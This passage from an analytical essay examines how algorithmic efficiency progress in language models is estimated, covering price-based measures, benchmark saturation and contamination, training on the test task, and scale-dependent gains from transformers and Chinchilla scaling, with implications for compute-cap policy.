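The paper's headline figure of about 3× a year comes from the second row, and a mathematics test gives nearly the same result, 3.3×. Without the best-value rule, the price of a given score from open models fell by only 1.2× a year. That is less than the assumed fall in hardware costs, so the adjusted estimate is 0.85×, which, taken literally, means that open models became slightly less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that buyers normally choose the cheapest model for the job, while many developers aim for speed or for abilities that these benchmarks don't test. The rule is reasonable for studying what buyers pay, but it selects unusually efficient models, much as Scher's record-holder lines do, and the best value available can improve just because there are more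 models to choose from, even if methods stay the same.

The study also shows that some of the progress came with higher spending on answers. Among the best-value models, the GPQA score rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 when the benchmark price was held constant. On the mathematics test, holding the price constant reduced the annual rise much less, from 2.6 to 2.2.

Measuring progress by price also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. A company that hosts an open model pays for chips and electricity, not for training the model or its teacher, so all of the savings from distillation count as progress. This is consistent with the paper's definition of algorithmic progress, which includes distillation.

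*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the price-based 3.2× half the weight in its pooled estimate of efficiency progress, and treats that figure's closeness to the pretraining rate as agreement between two kinds of measurement. But the cost of running a model and the compute used to train it can fall at different rates. If a developer cuts parameters and training tokens by the same factor, training compute falls by the square of that factor, so a 3.2-fold fall in running costs would mean a tenfold fall in training compute. A developer can also train a smaller model on more tokens, which makes it cheaper to run without reducing training compute.

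## Benchmark choice and contamination

An efficiency estimate compares the compute of models that perform equally well on a test, so it depends on the choice of test as much as on the compute figures. The choice of test also limits the sample to models that have been tested on it.

### Perplexity on Wikipedia and old newspapers

The 2024 regression could use WikiText and the Penn Treebank for models from 2012 to 2023 because language models don't quickly reach a ceiling on perplexity. But calculating perplexity requires the probability that the model gave to every token in the text. Companies rarely provide these probabilities for closed models, and few developers of recent models publish results on these texts.

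Perplexity per token also depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first has a perplexity of 20, the second has a perplexity of 10, because it spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens. As a check, Ho's team added a term for vocabulary size to the regression in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The halving time was 8.0 months (95% interval 4.0 to 17.1) instead of 8.4, and the predictions were no more accurate. This check is weaker than it looks, because most models tested on the same text had vocabularies of similar size, which left little variation for estimating the new term's effect.

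Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for each prediction, may matter more. Contexts are much longer than they used to be, which lowers models' loss. The team roughly estimated the yearly effect at 10–60% of the effect they attributed to algorithmic progress. Removing it would lower their estimate of progress from 2.7× a year to between 1.5× and 2.4×. It isn't clear that it should be removed, since several algorithmic advances were aimed at making long contexts practical.

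### Too hard for small models, too easy for large ones

Question-answering benchmarks include the closed models, but each can rank models only over a limited range of ability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found in *Training on the Test Task* that models trained before November 2023 score near chance on MMLU below about 10²² FLOP of training compute. Most of the models in the 2024 regression used less than that, so MMLU could not have ranked them.

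A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. A small model can then seem to match a much stronger one because neither can score much higher, which makes the compute saving look too large. This may have happened with gpt-oss-20b, which matched GPT-4's score on MMLU when both were close to the maximum.

Converting scores to logits doesn't solve the problem if the test contains mistakes. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions. Models that answer 90% and 99% of the questions correctly would then score about 86% and 94%, and the gap between them on the logit scale would shrink from 2.4 to 1.0.

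### Thirty-eight tests on one scale

Composite indices cover a wider range by combining easy and hard tests. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 rests on one equation:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted all the values at once by least squares. They fixed *D* at 0 and α at 1 for one common-sense test, WinoGrande, because otherwise the scale could shift or stretch without changing any predicted score.

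On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. A harder, hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3 would separate the two models much better, with predicted scores of 23% and 88%. The scores of models evaluated on both tests indicate how the two difficulties compare, so a model evaluated on only one of them can still be placed on the scale.

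The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The team dropped every model with fewer than four scores, because a capability estimated from so few tests is unreliable. This minimum favours well-known models. It would exclude an efficient model from a small developer that was tested on only two benchmarks, and a study of catch-up progress needs such models. Lowering the minimum left the estimates much the same but produced more outliers.

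The choice of benchmarks matters too. When the team dropped random sets of them, the yearly rise in the best capability ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units, with a median of 0.54. With the central compute slope and compute growth of 4.5× a year, those limits correspond to efficiency gains of 2.9× and 10× a year. This range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, since a set of benchmarks that stretches the capability scale would also steepen the compute slope. There is also no natural way to count benchmarks, since splitting one into two similar halves would nearly double its weight.

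A single number also hides differences between skills. Some Claude models did better than the equation predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Epoch AI now maintains a version of the index with 41 benchmarks and publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

The Artificial Analysis index that Scher used was simpler and weighted its ten tests equally. A model that gained 50 points on one test therefore gained five on the index, which was enough for it to cross one of his thresholds without improving on any other test. A saturated test also still counted for a tenth of the index, even though it no longer separated the best models. The sigmoid method handles saturation better, but it protects only partly against a single inflated score, because a least-squares fit also moves towards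 outliers.

### From 7.5× to 11× by changing the test

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens's team repeated their MMLU-Pro analysis on 785 models with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Most of the data in both analyses came from the same leaderboard, but the estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, or from 3.5× to 4.4× a year.

The difference is well within the error of the MMLU-Pro estimate. The test conditions also differed slightly, because Hugging Face put four worked examples in each mathematics prompt, while the scores the team added from Epoch AI came from prompts with none.

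The spread between individual models changed more. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficient on MATH Level 5. The team suggests this is because some developers targeted mathematics. A wider spread also makes compute records fall faster as the number of models grows. By the calculation used earlier for Scher's method, going from 5 models to 50 would lower the record 9-fold on MATH Level 5 and 4.8-fold on MMLU-Pro, even without any progress.

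### Leaked questions and practised tasks

Two kinds of training data can raise a model's benchmark score without improving the model more generally. The data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Or it may contain other examples of the same kind of task, such as choosing among four lettered answers.

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, made a similar distinction and used release dates to look for signs of both. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, comparing datasets released before each model's training data was collected with those released afterwards. The models were more likely to beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer on the older datasets. The newer datasets were not harder for a model fine-tuned on them. Between two early versions of GPT-3, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 and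 fell on later ones. Dates alone can't prove that a model saw the material, but the problem matters for trends because the longer a test has been public, the more chances later models have had to train on it.

Developers can screen training data for copied test questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meaning. Such a screen does not remove practice on the same kind of task, which is often what the data is meant to provide.

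### A bonus that grows with release date

If developers train later models on more material resembling the benchmark, a regression counts the resulting score gains as algorithmic progress. In the four-model example, suppose this training adds two points for each year after year 0. The four scores become 40, 44, 84 and 88. The compute slope *k* is still 20 points, but the time coefficient *g* rises from 10 to 12, so the estimated annual rate rises from 3.2× to 4.0×. In general, a bonus that grows by *h* points a year multiplies the estimated annual rate by 10 to the power *h*/*k*.

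The bonus can also distort the slope. If the two followers each got a four-point bonus and the other models got none, *k* would fall to 18, *g* would rise to 11, and the estimate would be 4.1×.

Because *k* is in the denominator, the same bonus causes a larger error where the slope is flat. The next table applies this to the four samples from Mertens and colleagues. It assumes an invented bonus, in which practice added 0.2 to the logit score between the first and last periods, enough to lift a score of 30% to 34%.

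| Sample | Compute slope | Estimated factor | Part due to the bonus | Factor without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major developers' smaller models | 1.096 | 1.7× | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| Major developers | 0.885 | 2.2× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| All models | 0.789 | 7.5× | 1.8× | 4.2× |
| Major developers' larger models | 0.467 | 51× | 2.7× | 19× |

A bonus of about four points would therefore account for most of the measured progress in the first two samples. In the last sample, it would inflate the estimate by the largest factor but still leave a large gain.

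### The same practice for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how large the real bonus is. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, and they don't regard it as cheating. For instance, Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of its Qwen models, and Meta chose the data for Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

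Their main sample has 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split it at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and regressed accuracy on pretraining compute and on whether a model came after the split. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

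The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, with three passes over the data. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which closed the gap. In one version of the regression, the remaining difference was −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lead of about six points for either group.

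Closing a gap with extra training doesn't prove that practice caused it, so the team also tried to create a gap. They fine-tuned only the older models, which then outperformed their original versions by about as much as newer models had outperformed older ones. Giving both groups more practice removed the advantage again.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that leaked questions explain the newer models' lead. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer the model considers the most probable continuation, and the newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the team listed the same answers as lettered options, as MMLU does, a large lead appeared. When they scored MMLU by the most probable continuation, the newer models' lead disappeared. Both formats used the same questions and required the same knowledge, so the newer models had mostly improved at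 answering multiple-choice questions.

Preparation for the test can also look like a difference in skill between developers. Before the correction, Qwen 1.5 scored clearly higher than Llama 2 relative to compute, while EleutherAI's Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the relationship between compute and score was nearly the same for all three families. Some of the hidden efficiency in Whitfill's theorem may therefore be test preparation.

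### How much progress is left

The team does find some algorithmic progress, although a gap of zero at equal compute, taken literally, would mean there was none. They drew the line of best scores at each compute budget, with and without the newer models, and measured the area between the two lines. The correction reduced that area to a sixth of its original size.

A regression on total compute can also miss efficiency gains when a developer trains a small model on extra text. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which came out nine months earlier and used similar compute. The newer model is small and was trained on far more text than would minimize loss for its compute. By Hoffmann's equation, it should therefore have about 15% more reducible loss than the older model, which is comparable to losing more than half its compute. If scores follow loss, Meta's methods became two to three times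 as efficient, offsetting this disadvantage, but a regression on total compute would record no change.

The correction was also much weaker on the two tests that Mertens's team used, reducing the newer models' lead by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Level 5. Both remaining leads were statistically significant. One reason may be that the practice material fitted these tests poorly. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. Removing six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question reduced the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

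Reducing the exponents behind the 7.5× and the 11× by those shares gives 5.1× and 5.0×. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the percentages come from a different, much smaller set of models and refer to accuracy instead of logits. But it suggests that practice may explain why progress looked faster in mathematics.

The correction has practical limits. It requires suitable practice data for every test and access to a model's parameters, which excludes most closed models. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

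### Reinforcement learning on the test itself

The result also depends on which practice data the researcher chooses. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

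They replaced this step with reinforcement learning in two stages. First, the model trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn what the test requires. Then it answers the benchmark's other questions many times, without access to the correct answers, and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. Changing the question used in the first stage moved the MATH500 score by less than one point. When the researchers trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, scores on the two halves were nearly equal, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions.

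Wang and Heckel applied the method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published results, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After the two-stage training, the lead almost disappeared, except for models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Their remaining lead suggests that they had learned more from R1 than familiarity with the task.

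This could affect estimates that credit reasoning training with large efficiency gains, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it does. The experiments covered small models, mostly ones already specialised in mathematics, and did not estimate a trend over time. The correction is also a form of reasoning training. If it teaches the base model to reason better, equal scores afterwards don't show that the other teams' gains were illusory.

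### Better practice as progress

A good argument for leaving the bonus in is that algorithmic progress, as defined here, includes better data, and data that teaches a model to answer questions is better for someone who wants questions answered. *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges that its regression can't separate improved data from improved use of data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves suggest that training on the test task may be the main way in which developers have got higher benchmark scores from the same compute. They compare it to the altitude training that helped runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train.

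The argument is sound for catch-up progress on a particular score. If practice lets a developer reach 60% on GSM8K with a tenth of the compute, the compute needed for 60% has fallen. But this kind of saving is hard to extrapolate, because a small amount of practice can produce a large jump once, and after that more of the same practice adds little. The mathematics practice came to about 600 million tokens over three passes, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2.

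Whether the gain carries over to other tasks matters more for frontier progress. Skill at answering multiple-choice questions is of little use outside exams, but practice on word problems may teach some mathematics. Ho and colleagues tested for a difference between benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores and benchmarks on which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones. At the central compute slope, that is about the gain from doubling compute, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The test also could not detect practice that helps equally on both groups, such as general training in following instructions.

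A researcher with access to the models can report the rate of progress before and after giving them all the same practice for the test. The first estimate indicates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls. The second is a better guide to progress that doesn't come from test preparation, provided that the practice is long enough for the older models to catch up and doesn't teach the ability being measured.

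## Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The corrections so far, including giving every model the same practice, still assume that a better method saves every developer the same proportion of compute. This is true if the method only shifts the performance curve to the left. If it also makes the curve steeper, small and large developers save different proportions, and no single halving time describes both.

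Suppose that an old method and a new one both score 20 with 10²⁰ FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 15 with the new one.

| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Score | Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 20 | 10²⁰ | none |
| 10²² | 50 | 10²³ | 10× |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 10²⁶ | 100× |

If the field takes four years to move from one method to the other, progress is 1.8× a year for a developer with 10²² FLOP and 3.2× a year for one with 10²⁴ FLOP. Followers also gain less than frontier developers. To match the score of 60 that an old model reached with 10²⁴ FLOP, a follower needs about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP with the new method. This reduces compute by a factor of 22 rather than 100, because the follower trains at a smaller scale, where the two methods differ less.

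A regression with a single compute slope averages these gains, so its estimate depends on which models are in the sample. If the sample contains one model of each kind at 10²¹ FLOP and one of each at 10²³ FLOP, the estimated gain is 6.3×. If the models are at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP instead, the estimate is 40×.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training old and new designs. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undid one improvement at a time. Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) gave a gain of 1.17×, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule less than 5%. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Moving it earlier in each layer gave a gain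 of 1.87×, and switching to a simpler type gave 1.09×.

Even these figures overstate the total. Multiplied together, they would make the modern transformer 3.4 times as efficient as one built like the 2017 original, but when the team undid all of these improvements at once, the difference was a factor of only 1.33. An old component tested in a new design looks worse than it was, so its replacement looks like a bigger advance. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T.

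The team then compared LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the standard recurrent networks before 2017, with 2017-style and modern transformers over a range of sizes. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 11 million parameters, and the transformers had 1.6 to 29 million. The team trained all the models on the same collection of web text and tuned each design the same amount. As compute increased, the modern and 2017-style transformers improved at almost the same rate, but the LSTMs improved more slowly.

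The figures have changed since the first version of November 2025. Many discussions still quote the older ones.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| The same at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Progress a year, 2012 to 2023 | 2.23× | about 2.1× |

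In the revised version, the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to compute to the power 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The transformer's efficiency gain grows with its compute to the power 0.39, so the gain becomes about 2.4 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute.

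The first version also extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its figure for the compute frontier in 2025, and got a gain of 21,400×. Ho's essay for Epoch AI connects the rate of 2.23× a year with this scale, but that rate comes from the smaller gain of 6,930× over the eleven years to 2023. The "frontier" is a trend line through notable models, and the largest training runs used over a hundred times as much compute.

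Gundlach and colleagues compare their 6,930× with the 22,000× that Ho's team extrapolated in 2024, and conclude that only a factor of about three remains unexplained. The two totals cover different periods, because the 22,000× starts in 2014. Over eleven years, a halving time of eight months would give about 93,000×, which leaves a factor of 13 unexplained, or 28 with the revised total. Comparing annual rates avoids this problem, and 2.1× a year is below the regression's 2.8× but well within its margin of error.

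### The rebalancing of parameters and data

About nine tenths of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the move to transformers and a change in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at roughly the same rate, an approach researchers call Chinchilla scaling.

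With 10²³ FLOP, the older advice leads to a network of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. By Hoffmann's equation, the best choice is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The team calculated this gain by assuming that Hoffmann's equation is correct and working out how much compute the older advice wastes, without training models to measure it.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
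|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× |
| 2 × 10²³ | 9.4× |

The rows follow from the paper's formula. The two recommendations are nearly the same around 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and diverge at larger budgets. The discovery would have made little difference to a developer with a small compute budget, but it could have saved a frontier developer most of the compute used in a training run.

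An appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a much smaller gain for the same change, from 1.75× for a run the size of GPT-2's to 4× for one the size of Google's PaLM, which used more compute than any run in the table. Ho's team predicted the losses for each scaling law with that law's own equation, whereas the later calculation uses Hoffmann's equation for both. The gain depends on scale in both calculations, but its size at the frontier depends on which equation is right.

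### Growing budgets that look like new methods

When efficiency gains depend on scale, a regression can misattribute the effect of growing compute budgets to steady algorithmic progress. For example, suppose developers use the old method from the first table in years 0 and 2 and the new one in years 4 and 6, and each time train two models, one with 100 times the compute of the other. If the budgets stay at 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, a regression on compute and date gives an estimate of 1.2× progress a year. If the budgets start at those levels and grow tenfold every two years, the estimate rises to 1.6× a year, even though the new method and its date are the same. A regression on only years 4 and 6, when all the models use the new method, shows no progress.

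Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own curves. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer and only increase the compute, at the 4.2× a year typical of frontier models, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer. Both results are correct, but only the second is useful for predicting what a developer who already uses transformers would gain by waiting a year.

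This explanation fits the 2024 regression, in which more than half of the models are not transformers. It accounts much less well for the faster estimates from recent models. Nearly all the models in those samples are transformers released after the Chinchilla result, so neither the switch to transformers nor Chinchilla scaling can explain Scher's median of 16× a year. A newer method whose gains depend on scale might explain it, but that needs separate evidence.

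### What retraining corrects

Controlled retraining avoids several of the earlier biases at once. One team trains every model and sets its compute budget, so what Whitfill calls the covariance between compute and hidden efficiency disappears. The sample also doesn't gain or lose laboratories, each model's compute is known rather than estimated, and no model learns from a teacher model whose compute isn't counted.

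The experimenter's skill remains a possible source of bias, because it may vary between methods. Developers of the 2010s trained LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to stop it from memorising a small dataset. The team's LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout settings and 5.9 without dropout. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute. The historical settings would therefore have made the transformer's advantage look far larger, and a better setting that nobody has tried could make it look smaller. The team found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas thousands of people have tuned transformers.

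The short passages of 128 tokens may have the opposite effect. Transformers use distant text better than recurrent networks do, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

A larger problem is how far the results are extrapolated. Ho points out in an essay for Epoch AI that the runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so reaching 10²³ means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slopes becomes a large error in the estimate. The revised paper makes the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, which changes the total gain from 3,360× to 485× or 35,860×. Over eleven years, those totals are equivalent to 1.8× and 2.6× a year. The annual rate is much less sensitive than the total, but only if the curves stay straight over the whole range. If the LSTM levelled off at a higher loss than the transformer,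 no amount of compute would let it catch up, and the gain would be infinite.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether the exponents differ. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, and a study of translation that found little difference between transformers and LSTM–transformer hybrids. They also extrapolate their own curves to 2017 and get a transformer gain of 91×, which they call slightly larger than earlier estimates. They cite estimates of 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP from Sanderson and colleagues, and 60× from Ho's team. However, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the gain at 7.2×, and its only figure close to 60× is a 61× quoted from older work on translation.

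The experiments also omit better data and post-training. In Patel and Han's controlled comparison, more of the gain came from data than from models. Ho adds that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain that improvement, but better data can.

### Two tests that found no change in slope

If new methods change the slope, regressions on existing models should be able to detect the change. Two such regressions have tested for it, and neither found a clear change.

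*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al.) tests three variations on its main equation. The first gives transformers their own exponents. The second lets the exponents change over time, in addition to the usual progress, and the third allows progress only through changes in the exponents. The table shows the best prediction error for each.

| Version of the equation | Prediction error |
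|---|---|
| Preferred, with fixed exponents | 0.0486 |
| Separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 |
| Usual progress plus drifting exponents | 0.0486 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No progress at all | 0.0631 |

The team concluded that changes in the exponents were negligible. An equation in which only the exponents changed over time predicted no better than one without algorithmic progress, and the coefficients for that change were tiny, around 0.001 to 0.01.

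But the equation makes each exponent depend on log *Y*, where *Y* is "the year", and if that means the calendar year, the test could hardly have come out otherwise. The natural logarithm of the calendar year rose by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so a coefficient of 0.01 would change an exponent by 0.00005. Raising the data exponent from 0.040 to 0.050 would take a coefficient of about 1.8, and the fitting procedure penalises large coefficients. If *Y* instead counts years from the start of the sample, a coefficient of 0.01 is not tiny, because over twelve years it would add 0.025 to an exponent of 0.040.

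The version with separate exponents for transformers is a fairer test, and its slightly worse predictions are evidence against a large difference in exponents. Still, the transformers in the sample are later and mostly larger than the other models, so the effect of a steeper scaling curve is hard to separate from the effect of a later date. The team's estimate of the transformer's gain doesn't settle the question either, because it comes from an equation in which transformers lower the loss by the same percentage at every scale. That assumption nearly rules out a gain that grows with compute, and the estimate rises only from 6.6× at 10²² FLOP to 7.2× at 10²⁵.

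Mertens's team ran the other test in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, letting the compute slope differ between their three periods. The slope was 0.642 in the first period, 0.128 higher in the second (standard error 0.169) and 0.160 higher in the third (standard error 0.193). Neither increase is statistically significant, and the team reports no evidence of a meaningful shift.

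The sample starts in October 2022, after developers had adopted transformers and Hoffmann's team had published the Chinchilla result, so it can't be used to test the two changes that matter most in the retraining study. With a standard error of 0.193, a later change would count as significant only if it raised the slope by about 0.38, or 59%. The move from LSTMs to transformers made the exponent 39% steeper, and the test would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting another change of that relative size during the sample period.

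The estimated increase in the slope is also not small. If the slope became 25% steeper, the efficiency gain would grow with compute to the power 0.25. The 95th percentile of compute in the sample is 1,321 times the 5th, so the gain would be six times as large there. The data are compatible with this increase, but also with a slope that became flatter.

### Progress at fixed compute

Gains that depend on scale matter most when compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 response to the retraining study from a research organisation, asks how much progress there would have been if nobody had trained a model with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Reading off the first version's curves, it finds 155× between 2017 and 2025, against 21,400× with the budgets that developers actually had. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every seven.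 (The first version itself mentions a gain of only 20× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which can't be right if the gain is already 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶.)

These doubling times depend on the start date. The baseline is an LSTM that developers could have built in 2012, and counting from that year gives doubling times of about 21 and 11 months. Almost all of the 155× comes from the move to transformers. The remaining changes multiply to less than 3× over eight years, so a developer who already had a transformer in 2017 and stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have seen very slow progress from better designs.

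Forethought also argues that the retraining study may understate the role of scale. Based on earlier papers, that study uses a fixed gain of at most 2× for mixture-of-experts designs. Forethought cites two other papers in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These figures differ too much to settle the size of the effect. But many recent models use this design, so it could help explain fast progress since 2023, which the two older changes cannot explain.

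Some gains may shrink with scale instead. Forethought mentions a paper that found that filtering the training data helps at small budgets but eventually does harm at large ones. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it, but knows of no experiment that measures this cleanly.

The policy consequences depend on how much of future progress follows the older pattern. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. Forethought argues that if most gains appear only in larger runs, the cap alone would hold back more progress than the drafters assume, and the case for restricting research is weaker. By the same reasoning, algorithmic progress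 is harder to slow while compute keeps growing, because a method that is 100 times as efficient at large scale is easy to notice even in a poor implementation.
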